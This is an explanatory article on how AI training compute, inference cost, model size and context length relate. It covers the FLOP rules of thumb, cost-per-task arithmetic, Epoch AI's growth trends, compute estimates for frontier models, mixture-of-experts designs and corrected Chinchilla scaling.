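# Compute scaling and efficiency gains in AI: why cost, model size and context length can move in different directions

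## What is growing and what is shrinking?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers create them by performing vast amounts of arithmetic, called "compute", on specialised chips. Since 2020, developers have put several times more compute into their largest models each year. Over the same period, the price of any given level of ability has fallen steeply, some new models have been smaller than the ones they replaced, and the amount of text a model can handle at once has grown from a few pages to several books.

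These trends concern different quantities, so they can all hold at once even though they can look inconsistent. The relations between the quantities are simple enough to write down.

### Parameters, tokens and the stages of a model's life

A language model consists mainly of a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) describes them as learned values that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. The number of parameters is the usual measure of model size, and it ranges from a few billion in small models to more than a trillion in large ones.

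Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The USCC gives the example of "unbelievable", which might become "un", "believe" and "able". The user sends input tokens, and the model writes output tokens. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and this working also counts as output. Providers sell access by the token, usually quoting one price per million input tokens and another per million output tokens.

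The unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures speed.

Most of the work of making a model has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text and the training software adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. Post-training then shapes how the model reasons and acts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a fairly elaborate version. The company trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, first on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever scored well. It then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists could do. After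 training, the parameters no longer change, and running the model to produce answers is called inference.

Model size can be measured in total or active parameters, and one can grow while the other shrinks. The two differ in the many recent models that use a "mixture of experts" design, which divides much of the model into parts and sends each token through only a few of them. The active parameters are the ones each token passes through. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total but only 49 billion active ones, about 3%. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion in total and 13 billion active. Total parameters determine how much memory a model occupies, while active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token requires.

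### Two rules for counting compute

Two rules of thumb connect these quantities:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a model performs about 2 operations per parameter for each token it processes, and about 6 for each token it is trained on. The 2 operations are multiplying a number by the parameter and adding the result to a running sum. Training requires the same forward pass, followed by a backward pass that calculates how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much work as the forward pass, which adds 4 operations and brings the total to 6.

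Kaplan and colleagues studied models in which every parameter was active for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, both rules use the number of active parameters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) follows this convention.

DeepSeek published the numbers needed to estimate the compute for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The company pretrained the model, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. Six times 49 billion times 33 trillion gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining. Running the finished model takes about 98 billion FLOP per token. Using the total parameter count in the training calculation instead of the active count would give an answer about 33 times too high.

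That estimate covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning needs a separate estimate because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes a method in which each token of an attempt requires a forward pass to generate it (2 FLOP per parameter), another to compare it with a reference copy of the model (2), and an ordinary training step (6). The total is about 10 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 for a pretraining token. Published figures for "training compute" normally include only the final training run, not the earlier experiments and failed runs.

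The rules also ignore attention, the operation a model uses to refer back to earlier tokens. This hardly mattered for the models of 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, left attention out because it typically made up less than 10% of total compute. Kaplan and colleagues worked mostly with passages of 1,024 tokens. But their fuller formula contains a term that grows with the length of the text. A model's width is how many numbers it uses to represent one token, and the attention term equals the main term when the number of tokens is about twelve times the width. For a model 8,000 numbers wide, the work per token would double at 96,000 tokens. Context windows, the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, now reach a million tokens. Newer designs such as DeepSeek-V4 considerably reduce the extra work, but for very long inputs the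 second rule gives a minimum rather than an estimate.

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), a study of how to choose a model's size when many people will use it, measures a model's lifetime compute as the sum of its training and inference compute. A training token requires three times the arithmetic of an inference token, so inference overtakes pretraining once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that is 99 trillion tokens. Google reported in 2026 that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its platforms, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. At that rate, 99 trillion tokens take about 23 hours. The comparison is loose because Google spreads its traffic over many models, most of them probably much smaller. Still, a popular model can easily use more compute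 in inference than in pretraining, which gives its developer good reason to keep the active parameter count low.

### From the price of a token to the size of a bill

FLOP counts measure work. What a customer pays depends on three other numbers:

total spending = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

This equation is true by definition as long as the price is an average over all billed tokens. The product of the first two terms is the cost per task.

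Suppose a company pays $10 per million tokens and a typical task takes 10,000 tokens, so each task costs 10 cents. The company then moves to a newer model that costs $5 per million tokens but works through problems at length and uses 100,000 tokens per task. Each task now costs 50 cents. The price per token has halved, but the cost per task has risen fivefold because each task uses ten times as many tokens. If the new model is also good enough that staff give it twice as many tasks, the total bill rises tenfold.

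Differences in token use of this order occur in practice. *OckBench* (2025) measured how many tokens models used on a set of reasoning problems and how many problems they solved. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 116,200 tokens and solved 21.5% of the problems. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 26,200 tokens and solved 67.5%. Going by their names, the small model has 9 billion active parameters and the large one 17 billion, so by the second rule the small one needs about half as much arithmetic per token. But it needs more than twice as much per problem, and about seven times as much per correct answer. This calculation leaves out attention, which would widen the gap, and the expense of keeping 397 billion parameters in memory, which would narrow it.

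The identity also applies to industry totals. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens Google processes had been growing about tenfold a year, as had a separate estimate for all providers together. At that rate, the average price per token would have to fall by 90% a year to keep total spending level. The totals do not separate growth in the number of tasks from growth in tokens per task, which mean quite different things for a customer.

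"Task" is the least stable term of the three. Asking a chatbot for a recipe in 2023 and having an agent rewrite a codebase in 2026 each count as one task. Cost per task can therefore rise because the same job has become more expensive or because people have moved on to bigger jobs.

### Following a fixed ability or following the best model

Most apparent contradictions about AI costs come from confusing two trends. One is the change over time in the lowest cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, such as a particular score on a test. The other is the change in the cost of using the best model available at each date, whatever its score.

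In a hypothetical example, the best model one year scores 60 on a test and costs $100 to run on it. A year later, a new small model also scores 60, for $15, while the new best model scores 80 and costs $500. The cost of scoring 60 has fallen by 85%, but the cost of running the best model on the test has risen fivefold.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT researchers, measured both trends in one set of data. It estimated the price of running models on three benchmarks, or standard tests, of science knowledge, mathematics and programming by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest token price available at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 per year, while the price of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. The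 second range is wide partly because only five to seven models set records on each test, and the data on programming are thin for both trends. The opposite directions of the two trends are therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the result with the same arithmetic as the spending identity. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small gain in performance takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record-holding model costs ten times as much to run as the last one. When they held the cost of the test constant, scores on the science benchmark improved only about half as fast, so a good part of the visible progress there coincided with higher spending per question.

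Training shows the same split. According to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, though estimates vary enormously. Developers of frontier models, those at or near the highest ability of their time, still use more compute each year because they are aiming for abilities that no earlier model had. Analysts combine the two trends in a measure called effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra compute.

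### Current rates of growth

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on November 5, 2026, tracks the main inputs. Three of its figures come up often in discussions of scaling, and each has a narrower meaning than its label suggests.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the top five language models grows by a factor of 5 each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. The estimate does not cover typical models.

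The figure for chips comes from an analysis by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI, published on October 29, 2026. It refers to the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, not of the world's total stock. Growth was about sixfold a year in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant.

Performance per dollar is an average over the chips buyers purchased, so the expensive chips that dominate the market count for more than cheaper ones. Epoch AI uses the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, which real workloads rarely reach. Its 90% confidence interval for growth is 36% to 66% a year.

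| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | 5× | 5.2 months | FLOP that developers used to train the top five language models, since 2020 |
| Compute of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | Combined computing power of new chips sold, since 2024, whether or not they are running yet |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | Peak performance per dollar of chip spending, in constant 2025 dollars, for chips sold from 2023 to 2025 |

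## Where has the growth in training compute gone?

At 5× a year, the training compute of the top five language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. It is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × length of run × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is commonly a third or less, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

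### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI fitted a trend to each of the first three numbers, using the largest models released since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply. They break down a growth trend of about 4.2× a year, slightly slower than the 5× figure. The three rates multiply to only 3.6× because Epoch AI lacks the chip count or run length for some models. Utilisation seems to have risen by about 10% a year, but only 22 models have estimates.

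The 5× trend can be roughly split into its sources. According to Epoch AI, run length among the top five models has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020. If chips also became 1.41× faster each year, the remaining factor of 2.5 must come from using more chips and using them better.

Training costs have grown 3.5× a year, more slowly than compute, which has grown 5× a year. This is close to what chip prices imply, since performance per dollar has improved 1.49× a year and 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4. But the improvement was uneven. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100.

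### Why very long runs do not pay

Suppose a developer wants the best model by a fixed date. Starting the training run earlier gives it more time but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the useful work done by a run of T years ending on that date is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is highest when T = 1/g.

Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3× a year and that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35× a year. The combined growth rate is then g = ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later.

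The confidence interval is wide, from 6 to 14 months, mostly because estimates of progress in methods range from 2× to 6× a year. The newer chip figure of 1.49× would shorten the best run length to about 8 months. Developers can add chips during a run, which weakens the argument somewhat, but anyone who buys chips today still gives up next year's better ones.

On the current trend, frontier runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year, unless developers added chips faster.

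### The largest known run and the largest data centre

The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of findings is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The summary is out of date on data centres, so it may be missing newer models too.

As of November 5, 2026, the largest known data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to the same company, now called SpaceXAI. Epoch AI puts the site's capacity at 1.5 million "H100-equivalents", meaning computing power expressed as a number of H100 chips. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, and Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

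Known training runs use far less compute than current hardware and past growth would suggest. In four months, at a third of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. Extending the trend of 5× growth per year from Grok 4 to November 2026 gives about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. No known run comes near either figure. Secrecy accounts for some of the gap. Josh You of Epoch AI notes in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed models are limited after early 2025, so the most recent part of the trend is based on few models. Developers also use their compute for other purposes, and GPT-5 is the best-documented case.

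### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI used to raise training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI instead released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, with roughly ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. GPT-5 followed in August and very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. This comparison is an outside estimate from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which also gives the probable reasons.

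One reason was a shortage of chips. In an interview for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips (GPUs) at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. Using around half of OpenAI's chips for three months would have left too few for serving users and running experiments.

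OpenAI had also found a cheaper way to improve its models. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that around September 2024, new techniques for training reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training match the performance that previously took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The factor of ten is rough because the data are limited and the saving varies between benchmarks.

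Scaling up post-training was attractive because spending on it started low. Tripling a $2 million post-training budget adds $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling a $200 million pretraining budget.

OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Such post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and it needs high-quality practice material that someone has to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Cheaper inference may have been another reason to use a smaller model. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could also have made a cheap model by distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's outputs.

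After GPT-4.5's disappointing reception, some observers concluded that larger pretraining runs no longer produced worthwhile gains. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, tested this using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months of 2024. It fitted a curve to their pretraining compute and benchmark scores, then extrapolated from GPT-4 to a model with ten times the compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the curve. Meta's models are a shaky basis for predicting OpenAI's, but the result fits Epoch AI's account that pretraining still improved models but had become the expensive way to do so.

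### How reinforcement learning uses compute

Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Generating an attempt accounts for only about 2 of the 10 operations per parameter counted earlier, but it takes up a much larger share of the time. This is because the model has to generate tokens one after another, which leaves most of each chip's capacity idle.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Taking the middle of each range, an hour of chip time in reinforcement learning yields between a half and a seventh as many FLOP as an hour in pretraining. Training compute in FLOP therefore understates the cost of reinforcement learning. Feedback is also sparser in reinforcement learning,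 where an attempt of many thousands of tokens may receive a single pass or fail, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token.

Post-training compute brought large gains early on, but it started from a low base. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase it tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute in eight months. Tripling it would then double the total training budget, whereas tripling it at the start added only about 2%. Developers also have to build new practice tasks quickly enough to keep the training useful. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that this growth could not continue for much more than a year.

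Transformer quotes a related prediction from Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. McGrew thought the scaling of pretraining was on hold until reasoning training reached "log-linear returns", meaning that each further gain of a given size requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Pretraining had long behaved this way. Once reasoning training did too, it would no longer offer unusually large gains for the compute used, and developers would have reason to scale the two together.

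### GPT-6 and the return to larger runs

Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. The forecast was correct. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and said it had trained the model in its largest run ever, using more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

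The split of the run's compute between pretraining and post-training is unknown. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the architecture and added only that much of the compute goes into safety and alignment.

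OpenAI gave no FLOP figure either, but the chip count allows a rough estimate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chips were Grace Blackwells, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Each has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the run at 90 to 120 days, without naming a source. If the chips averaged a third of peak speed, the run used between 6 and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be more than Grok 4 used and several times what GPT-4.5 used, but a large share of reinforcement learning would lower utilisation and reduce the total. Infobae's cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion multiplies the same run length by an assumed $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, so it is no more reliable.

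Even so, OpenAI's flagship models have probably grown more slowly than the 5× trend. Leaked data cited by Transformer suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips, the generation before the H100, for 90 to 100 days. It trained Astra for about as long on four times as many chips, each around seven or eight times as fast. These figures imply that training compute grew by a factor of 30 to 40 in the three and a half years between the two releases, or a little under 3× a year. If OpenAI trained Astra in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, growth would still be below 4× a year. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have lengthened its runs, whereas longer runs supplied a third of the growth in the wider trend.

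The 5× trend follows the models with the most training compute, which are often not the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more and did not clearly beat them. Compute also varies widely among 2026 models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute.

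Larger runs are coming. Huang said OpenAI would bring 400,000 GPUs online for what follows Astra. A run that used all of them for as long as Astra's would take about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Huang gave no date for one.

### Compute outside the final run

OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. Most of this money goes to experiments, synthetic training data and models that are never released.

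Denain and Wu estimated how much compute spending goes to the final training runs of released models. For OpenAI in 2024, they reused an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took compute spending from documents filed before the companies went public in January 2026. They then estimated the FLOP used to train each released model and converted it to dollars using assumed utilisation and chip rental prices, allowing for a three-month delay between spending and release.

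| Company | R&D compute spending | Period | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, which is too low because the calculation still includes the research behind them. The percentages are also shares of spending, and the final runs' share of actual FLOP is probably somewhat higher because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments.

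A developer that already knows which methods work could skip much of the experimenting, so companies behind the frontier should in theory devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. The possibility still matters for anyone who estimates a model's development cost from its final run, because that figure understates what the first developer paid but may come close to what an imitator would pay.

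The boundary of the final training run is unclear. A large model may generate training data for a smaller one, and it is debatable whether the larger model's compute should count towards the smaller model's total. OpenAI said other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, which raises the same question about their compute.

Data centres now have ample capacity for experiments as large as earlier flagship training runs. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data centre could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

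### How long can 5× a year last?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by 2.5× a year. If the largest training run grows by 5× a year, its share of new capacity doubles every year. A share that starts at 1% passes 10% in the fourth year and 100% in the seventh. Longer runs slow this growth, since a run that takes 1.4 times as long needs fewer chips at once, but only until runs reach the nine-month limit.

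The world has enough AI chips for larger training runs. Astra's 100,000 chips equal about 250,000 H100s, a little over 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. They are a much larger share of OpenAI's own capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Astra's chips would be about a seventh of the 2025 total, and around half of OpenAI's compute that year went to inference.

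Developers have kept up by spending more. Epoch AI estimated on November 18, 2026 that compute spending is growing 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the computing power they get per dollar also grows 1.49× a year, their total computing power grows by about 4.5× a year at OpenAI and 6× at Anthropic, enough to support training runs that grow by around 5×. But both companies rent most of their chips, and rental prices per GPU-hour rose by about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, so they may not get the full gain in computing power per dollar.

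Growth at this rate depends on taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* illustrates what would happen if they started at 20% and their compute grew 4× a year while the world's grew 3×. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. If the world's compute grew by only 2.5× a year, they would need all of it in about three and a half years.

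After that, these companies' compute could grow only as fast as chip production. Sustaining 4× annual growth would require investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double each year, even with better chips, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Josh You thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically by then. Otherwise, compute at the frontier would grow more slowly. It would still grow, because even constant spending adds new chips every year.

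## How can a smaller model match a larger one?

Training compute depends on both parameters and training tokens, so a developer can increase it without making the model larger. For about two years after GPT-4, leading developers seem to have increased training compute while making their models much smaller.

### Model size since GPT-1

OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and an estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, released in March 2023. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) wrote that models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024 if this trend had continued. Erdil instead estimated that GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship that year, had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

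Neither company publishes such figures, so Erdil worked backwards from price and speed. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also generated text about twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, the model between them. Epoch AI had modelled the cost of running GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on Nvidia's H200 chips. These cost estimates suggested that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, though Erdil thought this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The method is also less reliable for mixture-of-experts models, whose price and speed depend heavily on active parameters.

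Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide firmer evidence. By December 2024, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral Large 2 (123 billion) both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on an index of many benchmarks.

Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking. Some causes of the shrinking could happen only once, and larger models probably gain more from long reasoning because small ones are more likely to lose track. Erdil gave an 80% probability that most next-generation models, due in 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. This is still hard to check for closed models. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but its size remains uncertain because compute also depends on the amount of training data.

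Open-weight models have grown since then. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*.

Researchers have started to estimate the size of closed models from what they can recall. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used about 1,300 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the specialities of little-known computer scientists. Among 93 open-weight models of known size, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Li used this relationship to estimate the size of closed models, with a 90% range from about a third of each estimate to three times it. Several closed models are plausibly larger than the largest open-weight model in the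 sample, which had 1.6 trillion parameters. The method underestimates the size of models that often refuse to answer.

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, inferred a minimum size for each model from how well it predicts the next word of *Alice in Wonderland* and other texts that nearly every training set contains. For some closed developers, this minimum rose sharply from one generation to the next, while other closed developers' models seem to have stayed below a certain size.

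The newest flagships are probably among the largest. In April 2026, Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* described Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud as part of a new class of larger models. In July, the blogger thezvi, an outsider to Anthropic, guessed in *On Kimi K3* that 2.8 trillion parameters would be near the top of the possible range for Anthropic's Opus models and near the bottom for Mythos. If that guess is right, Mythos is larger than GPT-4.

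### Mixture of experts gives a model two sizes

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. The company's model card, *Kimi K2.6*, has enough detail to show where both numbers come from.

The model has 61 layers, and each token passes through them in turn. In place of one large block of parameters, 60 of the layers have 384 smaller blocks, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and selects eight to process it. Another expert, which is shared, processes every token. The layer adds up the results and passes them to the next layer, which has its own router.

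Each expert contains three grids of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. The model has 384 experts in each of 60 layers, which together hold about 1.01 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. Each token uses only nine experts per layer, or about 24 billion parameters. The remaining 8 billion active parameters are in attention and other parts that every token uses.

Kimi K2.6 has about 14 times as many total parameters as Llama 3.3 but less than half as many active parameters, so it needs less than half as much arithmetic per token. It counts as the smaller model when compute is the scarce resource, but not when memory is.

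All the experts have to be in memory because the model selects experts again for each token, and a long answer may use most of them. Kimi K3 activates only 16 of its 896 experts at a time, yet its parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. One published set-up for running it uses at least 64 AI chips.

### Dividing a budget between parameters and data

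A model can also make up for having fewer parameters by training on more text. The standard way to calculate how much more text it needs is based on the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Developers average this over a large sample, and a lower average means better predictions.

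In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to their final loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters on the right are constants estimated from the experiments. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and training set, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training set grows. Because the terms are added together, a decrease in the third can offset an increase in the second.

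A fixed training budget is best split so that 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would reduce the loss equally. If one of them helped more, the developer could do better by moving compute towards it. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best split is about 20 tokens per parameter, and that doubling the model size calls for doubling the data. They used this result to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed the much larger GPT-3. The earlier rule from Kaplan and colleagues favoured larger models trained on less data, so the change of rule by itself made models smaller for the same budget.

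The published constants were wrong, however. Hoffmann and colleagues had used three methods, and the formula disagreed with the other two. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, which one of the lead authors confirmed, and that rounding had made the printed constants worse. The corrected formula is:

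L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected ones give about 20, which is consistent with the other two methods and with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and found that its guidance held up. The best ratio still depends on the data. A study that Besiroglu and colleagues cite found that better text calls for fewer tokens per parameter.

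### Adding the cost of serving users

The Chinchilla rule minimises training compute and ignores everything that happens after release. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* instead fixes the quality of the model, as measured by its loss, and minimises the compute used over its lifetime:

lifetime compute = 6ND + 2N × tokens served

Both terms contain N. Shrinking the model reduces the second term in proportion, at the price of a larger D in the first.

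The corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.974 for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A model with half as many parameters would need about 3.65 trillion tokens to reach the same loss, and one with a quarter as many would need about 29 trillion.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (10²³ FLOP) | Lifetime compute, 1 trillion tokens served | 10 trillion served | 100 trillion served |
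|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 20 | 146 |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 104 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 15 | 78 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 31 | 31 | 34 | 66 |

The 35-billion-parameter model takes about 30% more compute to train than the 70-billion-parameter one, but half as much to serve each token. The savings offset the extra training compute, 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, after about 2.5 trillion tokens, which Google's platforms together process in about 35 minutes.

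Halving the model again is much harder to justify. The 17.5-billion-parameter model takes four times as much compute to train as the 35-billion one, and it uses less compute overall only after serving about 66 trillion tokens. Below roughly 11 billion parameters, the second term of the formula alone exceeds the total loss allowed for the two shrinking terms, so no amount of data would let the model match the larger one.

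The result depends heavily on the constants. With the original ones, the 35-billion-parameter model would need only about 2.6 trillion tokens, and even training it would take 8% less compute, which contradicts the finding that Chinchilla's split was close to the best.

The corrected numbers are also an extrapolation, since the experiments behind them stopped at about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* tested more extreme ratios by training 47 small models, one of them on 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicts, so the bottom row of the table is probably too optimistic. A developer also has to choose the model's size before training, when demand for it is still uncertain.

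Meta's Llama models moved in the direction the calculation supports. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and both families included a 70-billion-parameter model. At that size, training compute rose more than sevenfold, while the compute needed to serve each token did not increase.

Erdil names unexpected demand as one of the main reasons models shrank after GPT-4, since ChatGPT had brought in far more users than developers had planned for. Reasoning models then added to the pressure to keep models small, because they generate long chains of reasoning, which made cheap, fast tokens more valuable.

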